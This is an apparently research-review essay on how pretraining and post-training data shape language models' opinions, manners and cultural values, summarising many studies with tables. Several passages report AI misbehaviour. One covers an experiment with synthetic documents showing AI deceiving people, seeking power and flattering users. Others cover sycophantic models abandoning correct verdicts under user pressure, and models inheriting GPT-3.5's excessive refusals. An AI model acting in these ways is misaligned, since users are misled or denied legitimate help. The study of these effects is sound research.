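Much of the necessary data exists. *SLM-Mod* (2024) uses 5,000 removed comments and 5,000 that stayed up from each of 15 subreddits to train classifiers for moderators rather than conversational models. The full collection has 2.8 million removed comments. If they average 50 tokens each, which is a guess, they total about 140 million tokens, nearly as much as the Reddit text that Wang and colleagues used. But the collection lacks the surrounding threads, so it is better suited to testing how removed comments affect a model's phrasing than how they affect its replies.

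Several published experiments come close in one respect or another:

- Wang and colleagues also trained a model on only the harmless sentences from their Reddit posts, and it wrote less toxic text than the model trained on everything. This is the closest match, since both models learned from the same platform. But a classifier chose what to leave out, and it left out more than half of the Reddit text.
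- Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a language model rewrite hateful statements to remove the abuse but keep the meaning as far as possible. After GPT2-XL, another older model, trained on the rewritten text, the chance that at least one of its 25 continuations was toxic fell from 42% to 18%. Rewriting keeps the subject matter roughly the same, but the politer wording comes from the rewriting model, not from any community.
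- Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, gave models extra training on either short, popular Twitter posts or long posts that nobody had liked, shared or answered. One of them, Llama 3 8B, scored 64 for agreeableness on a personality questionnaire after the popular posts and 75 after the ignored ones.

Xing and colleagues also divided the posts by quality, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, and got the opposite result. Llama 3 8B was more agreeable after training on the low-quality posts (82) than on the high-quality ones (71). Selecting posts from one platform can therefore change a model's apparent personality in either direction, depending on the criterion. Nobody has tried selecting posts by moderators' decisions.

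### A chatbot built on private messages

ScatterLab built a public South Korean chatbot, Lee Luda (or Iruda), on private messages, which have no moderators. The chatbot had the persona of a 20-year-old student. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, ScatterLab trained it on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of the messaging app KakaoTalk, which the company had collected through two other apps. To reply, the chatbot picked one of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had written.

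More than 750,000 people used Luda within a month of its release. In January 2021, users complained that it was vulgar and made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. South Korea's privacy regulator later fined ScatterLab 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for misusing personal data, not for what the chatbot said.

Luda sent strangers messages that real people had written to someone they knew, which makes it the most direct example of a chatbot taking its manners from other people. Close friends can often say things to each other that would offend anyone else. A message can also change its meaning in a new conversation. "I can't stand them either" might be about noisy neighbours in the original chat and about an ethnic group in the next. We can't tell from this case how much of the offence came from the messages themselves, from how the program chose them, or from users who provoked it.

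### Adding good examples

Developers can also add text that shows the behaviour they want. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared this with filtering. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on the original text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news stories and science fiction, to the original text. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other.

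Each model then answered questions about what an AI assistant would do in a given situation by choosing between a good and a bad option. The bad options included deceiving people, seeking power and flattering the user. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not the other.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
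|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Original, plus examples of bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Original, plus examples of good conduct | 9% | 6% |

Good examples helped far more than filtering, even in situations that the documents didn't cover. Tice and colleagues point out that the documents often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model was trained on very little text about such situations. The results also fit the hypothesis that post-training selects a character the model has already learned, since the documents describe an AI assistant's character.

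Much of the difference remained after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the original text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better after post-training than the one trained on the original text. Li and colleagues found a similar result with 4chan text.

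These results are strong evidence about values but weaker evidence about manners. The models chose between written options and never had to respond to an annoyed user, and each version had only one training run. The good examples also came from other language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini, so they pass on whatever those models had learned from human ratings.

The documents worked almost as well when they appeared only in the last 1% of base training, in about a tenth of the quantity. The finished assistant then chose the bad option 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the documents appeared throughout. If manners work the same way, a small set of documents that a developer commissions and adds late in training could matter more than billions of words of forum conversation.

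## Experiments and correlations that link post-training data to a model's values

Supervised fine-tuning can shift the opinions a model expresses within the first tenth of training, and the same base model can end up with quite different opinions depending on whose replies it imitates. Researchers have studied models' opinions more closely than their manners, because it is easier to classify a reply as "for", "against" or "neutral" than to judge whether it is considerate. Opinions are still useful evidence about conversational norms, because declining to give one is a norm, and so is giving way when someone disagrees. Researchers have tracked this tendency to give way through the training of 30 open models.

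### Left-leaning text and left-leaning models

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the political leanings of training data with those of the models trained on it. They studied Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three open model families trained on different corpora. They took between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each training set, excluding code and mathematics, and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

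At least 93% of the documents in every set had no clear leaning. Among the rest, there were between 1.66 and 6.29 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

| Training data | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | Olmo 3 base | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (midtraining) | Olmo 3 base | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
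| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | Falcon2 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (pretraining) | Pythia | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3's SFT data | Olmo 3 after SFT | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3's DPO data | Olmo 3 after DPO | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

The real imbalance may be larger, since the classifier recognised 75% of right-leaning news articles in a test but only 59% of left-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from well-known American news outlets, and 85% of those in the Dolma 3 sample came from left-leaning outlets. This count adds little evidence, because their list has 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones.

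The last column of the table comes from a separate measurement, covering eight policy issues such as migration limits, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue, the researchers counted the documents that support it ($S$) and oppose it ($O$), and computed

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O},$$

so that 300 documents in favour and 100 against would give 0.5. To get the models' stances, they asked each model to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, varying the wording and collecting 2,160 answers per statement. They then checked whether the issues with the strongest support in the data also had the strongest support from the model. Over seven pairings of a dataset with a model, the correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

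Each correlation behind this average rests on only eight points, one per issue, so the margins of error are wide. For Pythia, which gave many unusable answers, the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.93. Five of the seven pairings also involve Olmo 3 at different stages. If each model family counted once, the average would be about 0.82.

A more serious problem is that the pretraining corpora are nearly identical in their politics. Their stances correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so almost any of them would "explain" almost any of the models. Falcon2's stances correlate with those of its own corpus, RefinedWeb, at 0.88, and RefinedWeb's correlate with the Pile's at 0.997. Given these two figures, the correlation between Falcon2 and the Pile must lie within

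$$0.88 \times 0.997 \pm \sqrt{(1 - 0.88^2)(1 - 0.997^2)} \approx 0.88 \pm 0.04.$$

Falcon2 wasn't trained on the Pile, but the Pile matches the model's politics about as well as its own training corpus does. The comparison therefore can't show that a model's politics came from the particular text it was trained on.

Opinions on different political issues also tend to go together. Someone who favours more welfare spending, for example, usually favours more environmental protection. The eight issues are therefore closer to one left–right scale than to eight separate tests. Much of the correlation may mean only that the corpora and the models both lean left, and other researchers had already found that many models do.

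Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not proof of cause. Their best evidence about timing is that the Olmo 3 base model's answers already fell on the same side of these issues as the finished assistant's. A corpus that leaned right, or that combined left-wing economics with strict migration policy, would allow a much better test, but no large open corpus like that seems to exist.

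### The same base models, fine-tuned on different conversations

Experiments can establish cause by changing the data while keeping the model the same. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, separately on two datasets. One was the English part of WildChat, in which OpenAI's chatbots answered real users. The other was Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

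They tested the models repeatedly during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model wrote five replies to each question, and GPT-4o estimated how likely it was that a reply supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. A model's value on a topic is the average of these estimates:

$$v_\theta(T)_s = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\right].$$

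Here $\theta$ is the model, $T$ the topic, $s$ one of the three stances, $x$ a question and $y$ a reply. A neutral score of 0.6 on immigration means, roughly, that 60% of the replies took no side. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92 of them.

The drift magnitude is the change in this score over a stage of training:

$$M_s = v_{\text{end}}(T)_s - v_{\text{start}}(T)_s.$$

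The drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the score comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point.

On immigration, the smallest Llama model's neutral score rose by 0.38 when it trained on WildChat, with a drift time of 0.09. The change may have been even faster, because Bhatia and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps out of roughly 6,000. About 9% of the way through training was the earliest they could have seen it. When the same model trained on Alpaca, its neutral score rose by only 0.01, while its support for immigration rose by 0.15.

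The two datasets differ in much the same way as the models trained on them. Among examples that touched on the test topics, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported the topic. Of the 500 neutral WildChat conversations that Bhatia and colleagues examined, 62% were refusals and the other 38% presented several sides. By these figures, about 45% of the WildChat conversations on these topics were refusals.

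Both runs used the same base model, so the choice of dataset must have caused the difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate which feature of the dataset mattered. WildChat has more than five times as many training examples as Alpaca, its requests come from real people, and a later model wrote its replies. The refusals are the most plausible cause of the rise in neutrality, and Bhatia and colleagues trace them to GPT-3.5, which was known for refusing too much. If they are right, the new model learned GPT-3.5's norm about which subjects to avoid with strangers.

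### Ranked replies moved opinions less, with exceptions

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their fine-tuned models on two public sets of ranked replies, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and compared three training methods. PPO, the classic version, penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point. SimPO uses no copy and trains the model to make the preferred reply more probable than the other by a fixed margin.

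Their conclusion is that preference optimization changes values little or not at all. The published changes after training on UltraFeedback fit that conclusion unevenly.

| Topic | PPO, support | PPO, neutral | DPO, support | DPO, neutral | SimPO, support | SimPO, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
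| Climate action | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

A rise of 0.27 in support for climate action is too large to call minimal. Alpaca raised support for immigration by only 0.15, and Bhatia and colleagues count that change as evidence that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values. Even PPO, by design the most conservative of the three methods, moved support for climate action by 0.20. All three methods also made the model less neutral on all three topics. It would be fairer to say that ranked replies usually moved opinions less than WildChat did, but sometimes moved them a good deal.

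The researchers attribute the small changes to the training pairs, most of which contained a preferred and a rejected reply that took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. To test this, they had another model write pairs of replies to 9,453 prompts, with one reply supporting a position and the other opposing it. They then trained the WildChat version of the small Llama model on these pairs. With DPO, the model's support for abortion rose by 0.84 when the supportive replies were preferred, and its opposition rose by 0.90 when the researchers reversed the labels. SimPO raised support by 0.43 but didn't raise opposition, and PPO barely changed either.

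Preference training can therefore overturn what a model learned from example conversations, if the people who rank the replies care about the opinions in them and the method allows large changes. Neither condition is fully met with the usual public datasets.

### Mixing two groups' opinions in known proportions

WildChat and Alpaca differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much text expressing an opinion a model must be trained on before it adopts that opinion. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the proportions of opinions in the training data exactly. They used American survey questions on which most members of one group answered differently from most members of another. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with a college degree and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical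 Protestants and everybody else.

For the two parties, 200 questions qualified. The researchers reworded half of them in 25 ways each, which gave 2,500 training examples, and kept the other half for testing. They built eleven versions of the training set with the same questions, increasing the share of answers that came from Democrats from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained three base models on each version.

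Suppose a model matches the first group's most common answer on $n_1$ questions and the second group's on $n_2$. Its agreement score is

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2},$$

which leaves out answers that match neither group. If $p$ is the first group's share of the corpus, the amplification score is

$$\text{Amp} = \begin{cases} \text{Agr} - p & \text{if } p > 0.5, \\ p - \text{Agr} & \text{if } p < 0.5. \end{cases}$$

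A positive amplification score means that the model's answers are more lopsided than its training data. After SFT on a party corpus that was evenly divided, Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.51, almost exactly even. Its amplification averaged 0.138 over the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%. The larger group supplied an average of 75% of the answers in those mixtures, so the model sided with that group on about 89% of the questions on average.

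The researchers compared SFT alone with four longer sequences. Some of these used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question (here eight) and learns from those that score above average. In the longer sequences, only the last stage used the uneven corpus. The table gives the average share of answers that sided with the larger group across all three models and all three pairs of groups, calculated from the published amplification scores. A model that reproduced the split in its corpus would score 75%.

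| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 92% | 68% |
| SFT only | 90% | 70% |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 88% | 66% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 84% | 67% |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 79% | 65% |

Sequences that end in DPO amplify most, as does SFT alone. Sequences that end in GRPO amplify less, and least when DPO comes just before it. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO learns only from differences among a model's own answers. After DPO, the model is so confident that its eight answers to a question are often the same, so they earn similar rewards and GRPO has little to learn from.

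On new questions, the models still leaned towards the larger group, so they had learned something more general than a list of answers. With every sequence, they leaned less on average than the corpus did.

### How much of the amplification comes from reading off one answer

The program that scored these models always selected the most likely option, the same setting that turned a 76% majority into 100% in the earlier example of two communities. A model that had accurately learned a 70/30 split from its corpus could therefore still get an amplification score close to 0.3.

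Liu and colleagues argue that this isn't the cause, because some amplification remained when they used the models' full probabilities. But the amplification shrank for every sequence, and most for SFT alone. A weakness of their check is that it compares the model with the full range of answers that each group's members gave, while the training examples contained only each group's most common answer.

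Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options. A model that assigns this option a probability of 70%, matching the Democratic share of its corpus, is 0.15 away from the Democrats and 0.25 away from the Republicans. The difference between those distances is 0.10, which equals the distance between the two parties, so the model counts as agreeing completely with the Democrats. Its amplification score would be 0.3, even though it had copied its corpus exactly.

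The case against DPO is stronger. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0, where the model finds all the options equally likely, to 1, where it is certain. After training on an evenly divided corpus, confidence was below 0.25 with SFT alone but about 0.7 with SFT followed by DPO. The SFT models still gave both answers substantial probability, so a developer who picks answers at random according to those probabilities would get the minority's answer quite often. After DPO, the probability was largely on one answer per question. With SFT alone, much of the exaggeration therefore probably depends on how developers run the model.

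Amplification mostly disappeared when the researchers trained and tested the models with written reasoning before each answer. The share of answers siding with each group then stayed close to that group's share of the corpus, although it still rose as the group's share of the corpus grew.

Liu and colleagues don't establish why reasoning has this effect. A likely reason is that the model no longer chooses in a single step. When it answers directly, it picks the majority's option even if that option is only slightly more probable. When it reasons first, it writes a short argument, and details of the question can lead it to favor either side. By the time it reaches the options, its confidence in one of them is close to 1. The minority's view can therefore win on some questions, roughly in proportion to its share. If this is right, assistants that reason before they reply may preserve more of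 the variety in their training data than assistants that answer immediately.

### Opinions that pass through maths homework

Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether the larger model's opinions carry over even when its answers contain none. They trained pairs of Llama models to side with opposite groups, then had each model answer 5,000 questions from an ordinary test. One test consisted of sentences with a blank to be resolved like a pronoun, another of exam questions, and the third of math word problems for schoolchildren. They then trained three smaller models on these answers and gave them the opinion questions.

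The small student models leaned the same way as their teachers. On average, the gap between students of opposite teachers was positive for every test, every pair of groups and every student model, including those from the Qwen and Olmo families. It appeared even on opinion questions that the teachers had never trained on. The mathematics result is the most surprising, since a worked answer about buying apples doesn't obviously reveal a view on gun control. The experiment doesn't explain how the lean passes from teacher to student.

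A developer who wants the useful answers in WildChat's chat logs without GPT-3.5's attitudes might delete every political conversation and every refusal, but these results suggest that some of the attitudes could remain in the remaining conversations. Nobody has run the same test on manners, but they should be easier to pass on, because nearly every reply has a tone and very few contain a political view.

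### When a model gives way to the user

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model changes its answer to suit a user who disagrees without offering an argument, such as one who just insists that there are 90 days between 1 March and 1 June. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed this behaviour through 741 checkpoints of 30 open model lineages. A lineage is the series of versions from early pretraining to a released model.

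Each test begins with a short confession, for instance by someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, testing both "wrong" and "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then gives the opposite opinion, challenges the answer ("Are you sure?" or "Your answer is so stupid"), or makes a neutral remark. Finally, the model gives a second verdict.

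The neutral remark is there because models also drop verdicts for no reason. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B did so with a probability of 0.46. Huang and Cai therefore measure how much more often the model changes its verdict under pressure:

$$S_{\text{op}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{r} \left[\text{flip}(r, \text{opposing opinion}) - \text{flip}(r, \text{neutral remark})\right].$$

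Here $r$ is the first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", and flip is the probability that the model changes it. A score of 0 means the user's opinion made no difference.

In most lineages, models already gave way to users before post-training. When it began depended on the data:

- In Olmo 3 7B, the score jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the point in midtraining when instruction data entered the mix.
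- K2-Horizon 3.7B gave way from the first checkpoint that the researchers tested, and showed no lasting trend through the rest of pretraining.
- Apertus 8B, a Swiss model, stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with SFT.

The score typically changed by about 0.11 between the base model and the released one, rising in some lineages and falling in others. At least for this test, that counts against the common view that people's ratings create sycophancy by rewarding agreement.

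Huang and Cai recorded how much each checkpoint yielded to pressure on each of 240 confessions and tested how well this pattern predicts the released model's. They first removed whatever they could predict from the verdicts that each checkpoint drops without pressure. A score of 0 means that the checkpoint's pattern adds nothing, and 1 means that it predicts the released model's pattern perfectly.

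Across 29 lineages, the base models had a median score of 0.03. After SFT, the models from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open assistant, scored between 0.39 and 0.89. After DPO, models from a wider set of lineages scored between 0.78 and 0.97. The pattern therefore forms mostly after pretraining, partly through imitation (SFT) and partly through ranked replies (DPO).

Two assistants built on the same base model can therefore have different weak points. When the user defends the peanut cookies, the chance that Hermes 3 abandons its verdict rises from 12% to 94%. For Meta's assistant, built on the same Llama base, it rises only from 49% to 60%. For Tülu 3 8B, using the model's own DPO checkpoint as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using another assistant from the same base removed 19%.

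Some of this is expected, since a checkpoint from late in training has had little time to change before release. The comparison with other assistants from the same base is more informative, although those assistants differ in data, method and length of training all at once. Five Olmo 3 models are an exception. They went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no training on example conversations in between. Without that imitation stage, they kept more of the base model's habits, and the base model predicted between 33% and 94% of their final pattern.

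### Whether pretraining or fine-tuning decides

Much of the apparent disagreement between these results about when a model acquires its values comes from what the researchers asked. Ceron and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree with a statement, which shows the side a model takes when it has to take one. Olmo 3's positions were set by the end of pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues let models answer freely, so their scores also depend on whether a model takes a side at all. WildChat mostly changed whether models took a side. A model can keep the leaning it learned from the web while learning, within a few hundred training steps, not to express it.

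Olmo 3's fine-tuning data also lean the same way as its pretraining data, so comparing its stages can't show which would have more influence if they conflicted. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence. With only 2,500 examples, SFT could bring Llama's agreement with Democrats to anywhere between 0.00 and 0.99 on the questions the examples covered. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced corpus removed the lean, however strong it was, while DPO on a balanced corpus left most of it in place. But these corpora contained only opinions, and the effect was much weaker on new questions.

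So fine-tuning seems to have the most control over whatever its examples cover, and pretraining over the rest. Political documents make up less than 3% of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, so many political opinions from the web could survive it. But every example conversation shows how an assistant addresses a user. If the same pattern holds for manners, SFT should override the tone of web forums more thoroughly than their politics. The experiment in which fine-tuning erased the effect of 4chan text on toxicity is consistent with this.

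A model's values seem to depend on when it first reads a substantial amount of text about, or in the voice of, an assistant, whatever developers call that stage. Olmo 3 became much more inclined to give way during midtraining, which is officially part of pretraining but is when its developers added instruction data. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout.

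### How far opinions can stand in for manners

Someone can oppose the death penalty politely or rudely, so an opinion is weak evidence of manners. The mixture experiments and the study of political documents measure only opinions, so they support conclusions about conversational norms only by analogy. Even two measures of attitudes can change differently. When Liu and colleagues gave their models three tests of social bias, the results didn't consistently follow the changes in opinion.

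The analogy between values and manners is weakest for ranked replies. Bhatia and colleagues found that the replies in public preference data differ mainly in length, tone and style, which is why the models learned little about immigration from them. But tone and style are a large part of manners, so the models could have learned a lot about how to speak to people from the same data. The finding that SFT sets a model's values and preference training mostly preserves them may therefore not hold for manners. That would fit Lambert's view that an assistant's warmth comes mainly from preference training.

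Opinions and manners overlap most in refusals. A stance classifier counts "I'd rather not say" as neutral, so a rise in neutrality can reflect a change in which topics a model treats as appropriate to discuss, or a shift towards balanced answers, which is a different norm. The smallest Llama model's rise of 0.38 on immigration probably reflects both, since the WildChat conversations contained refusals and balanced answers.

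Of the behaviours studied, giving way under pressure is the closest to a conversational norm, because it is a way of handling conflict. Huang and Cai measured it by a one-word verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that they could compare base models with finished assistants. Their score doesn't capture whether a model apologises at length before changing its verdict or changes it without comment, or whether it thanks or mocks the user when it stands firm.

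## Value surveys given to models: which countries they resemble and how reliable the answer is

When researchers give a language model a values survey without saying whose answers they want, the model usually answers more like people in northern Europe or New Zealand than like people in Jordan or Ghana. This pattern has held across many models. Claims about which country a particular model resembles are much less reliable, because a change in the prompt's tone can greatly change the same model's answers. Answers that resemble those of people in Western countries are also weak evidence about training data, since they could have several other causes.

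### From one answer to a point on a map

Researchers usually compare models' answers with the World Values Survey (WVS), which has questioned representative samples of people in more than 90 countries since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to draw a map of countries. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, national goals and what children should learn at home. The map's horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones.

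Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on this map. They told the model that it was "an average human being", gave it a survey question and allowed only a number as the answer. One question was whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing (1), something the respondent doesn't mind (2) or a bad thing (3). For all but the oldest model, they used ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", and averaged the resulting positions.

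To compare the model with people, they subtracted the human average from its answer and divided by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Suppose that people average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7 (both figures are invented). A model that answers 3 then scores

$$z = \frac{3 - 1.5}{0.7} \approx 2.1,$$

about two standard deviations less keen on authority than the average person. Each question $i$ also has a weight for each axis, $a_i$ and $b_i$, which depends on which answers tend to go together among people. The model's position is

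$$x = 1.81 \sum_i a_i z_i + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61 \sum_i b_i z_i - 0.01,$$

where the constants stretch the result to fit the published map. If the authority question has a weight of 0.3 on the vertical axis, the answer 3 moves the model up by about 1.0. The answer 2 would have moved it up by only 0.3, so one changed answer can shift a model noticeably. The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, which means that two countries at the same point can still disagree about a lot.

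### Early results

In the first large study of this kind, in 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls to nine models, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026). Models trained on human feedback leaned left compared with American demographic groups, and reflected some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, according to *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026). Esin Durmus and colleagues then used international surveys and found that a model's answers were closer to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries than to those of people elsewhere.

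Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was closest to Finland on the map, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they varied on the other axis. When the prompt told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in a particular country, its average distance from the real countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36.

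The distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of real Finns rose from 0.20 by default to 2.43 when the model answered as a Finn. Its default answers therefore probably didn't come from imitating what it had learned about Finns. They may be close to Finland's simply because they are tolerant and fairly secular.

### More recent models

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used the same ten questions to test four newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. They asked each model how likely each answer would be in a population, rather than for a single answer. Their map has smaller units, and the average country sits 0.40 from its centre. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 from the countries' real positions. The models' default is therefore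 not a neutral world average, since the centre of the map would have been closer.

Naming the country cut the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24, although every model except Gemini still placed countries too far towards self-expression. The models' answers were also somewhat out of date, on average resembling the survey from 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were four of the five countries they placed least accurately. Daryani and colleagues point out that most of these countries have languages with plenty of text on the web, so a shortage of text can't fully explain these errors.

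Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested how the wording of a prompt changes a model's answers. They asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and English in Kenya. One version of the prompt changed only the language. The others added "I am from [country]", told the model to answer as if it came from that country, or asked how someone from there would answer.

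The table shows how much closer each version brought the model's answers to real people's, compared with its answers in English with no country named. Those baseline answers were about 0.31 to 0.37 away from people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number in the table means the answers moved further away.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as if from there | Predict someone's answer |
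|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Even the best of these removes only about a fifth of the gap. Changing the language changed the answers by more than 0.1 on average, but for three of the four models it moved them slightly further from the answers of people who speak that language. An assistant that replies in Arabic therefore doesn't necessarily express values common among Arabic speakers.

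The gains were largest for questions about religion and small or negative for many questions about trust in institutions. With every model, the gains were small for Britain, Canada and the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues think this is because those countries needed smaller adjustments. That would fit with the models' default answers already being close to those countries' answers, but the experiment measured how prompts change answers, not which country a model resembles without them.

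Models built for a particular region were no better at matching the answers of people there. When asked to predict the answers of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, the Arabic model Jais moved 0.022 further from their actual answers, while the four general models moved 0.036 to 0.121 closer. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model and found that none matched its home country best. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst of all on Chinese respondents. Size may be part of the reason, since Jais has 8 billion parameters and Qwen3-4B was the smallest of the three compared.

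### How much disagreement within a country survives

A model can match a country's average answer and still miss how much people there disagree. Ziaei measures this with dispersion retention, the spread of the model's simulated answers divided by the spread of real people's answers:

$$\sigma_r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}}{\sigma_{\text{people}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and 0 means it gives everyone in a country the same answer. Ziaei calculates the ratio for each question in each country and then averages the results.

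The test pairs real World Values Survey (WVS) respondents from 12 countries with survey questions, for a total of 10,000 pairs. For each pair, the model reads a description of the respondent in about 60 words and has to give the number that person chose as their answer. One description is of a 68-year-old Australian man who is Roman Catholic, strongly traditional, trusting and moderately active in the community. The six questions cover the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders, confidence in religious institutions, confidence in the government, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether wife-beating is justifiable.

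Ziaei followed one model from base to finished assistant, from Llama 3.1 70B through the stages of Tülu 3, which is built on it. Ziaei then trained the DPO version further, again with DPO, on 100,000 answers to other WVS questions. In the table, "Western" means Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The other countries are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

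| Stage | Exact answers | Dispersion retention | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Finished assistant | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version, plus survey training | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The spread of simulated answers halved at supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. A gap between Western and other countries appeared at the same stage. After survey training, the Western countries kept 0.70 to 0.87 of their spread, while Ethiopia kept 0.16 and Nigeria 0.11. When asked whether wife-beating is justifiable, the survey-trained model answered "never" for all 1,544 people it simulated, whereas Kenyans' real answers averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. GPT-4o, which had no survey training,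 also gave everyone the same answer.

The prompt format could have caused some of the loss of spread or the Western gap, since both appear exactly where the format changes. The finished models received the task as a chat, with an instruction to answer exactly as the person would. The base model can't hold a chat, so it received the description and question as plain text to complete. Running the fine-tuned model on the plain-text version would help separate the effect of the format from the effect of fine-tuning.

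The base model's extra variety was also partly noise, since its spread of 1.22 is larger than real people's. But its overall distribution of answers matched people's better than any other model's in the study. SFT therefore seems to have removed some real disagreement along with the noise, unless the change of format caused the difference.

Accuracy is a poor guide here. A program that gives the most common answer to each question, regardless of who is answering, is right 52.6% of the time. Of the eleven models without survey training, only GPT-4o beat it, with 52.8%. A program that gives the most common answer in each country scores 63.2%, more than any model. Much of the improvement from survey training could therefore be better prediction of majority answers.

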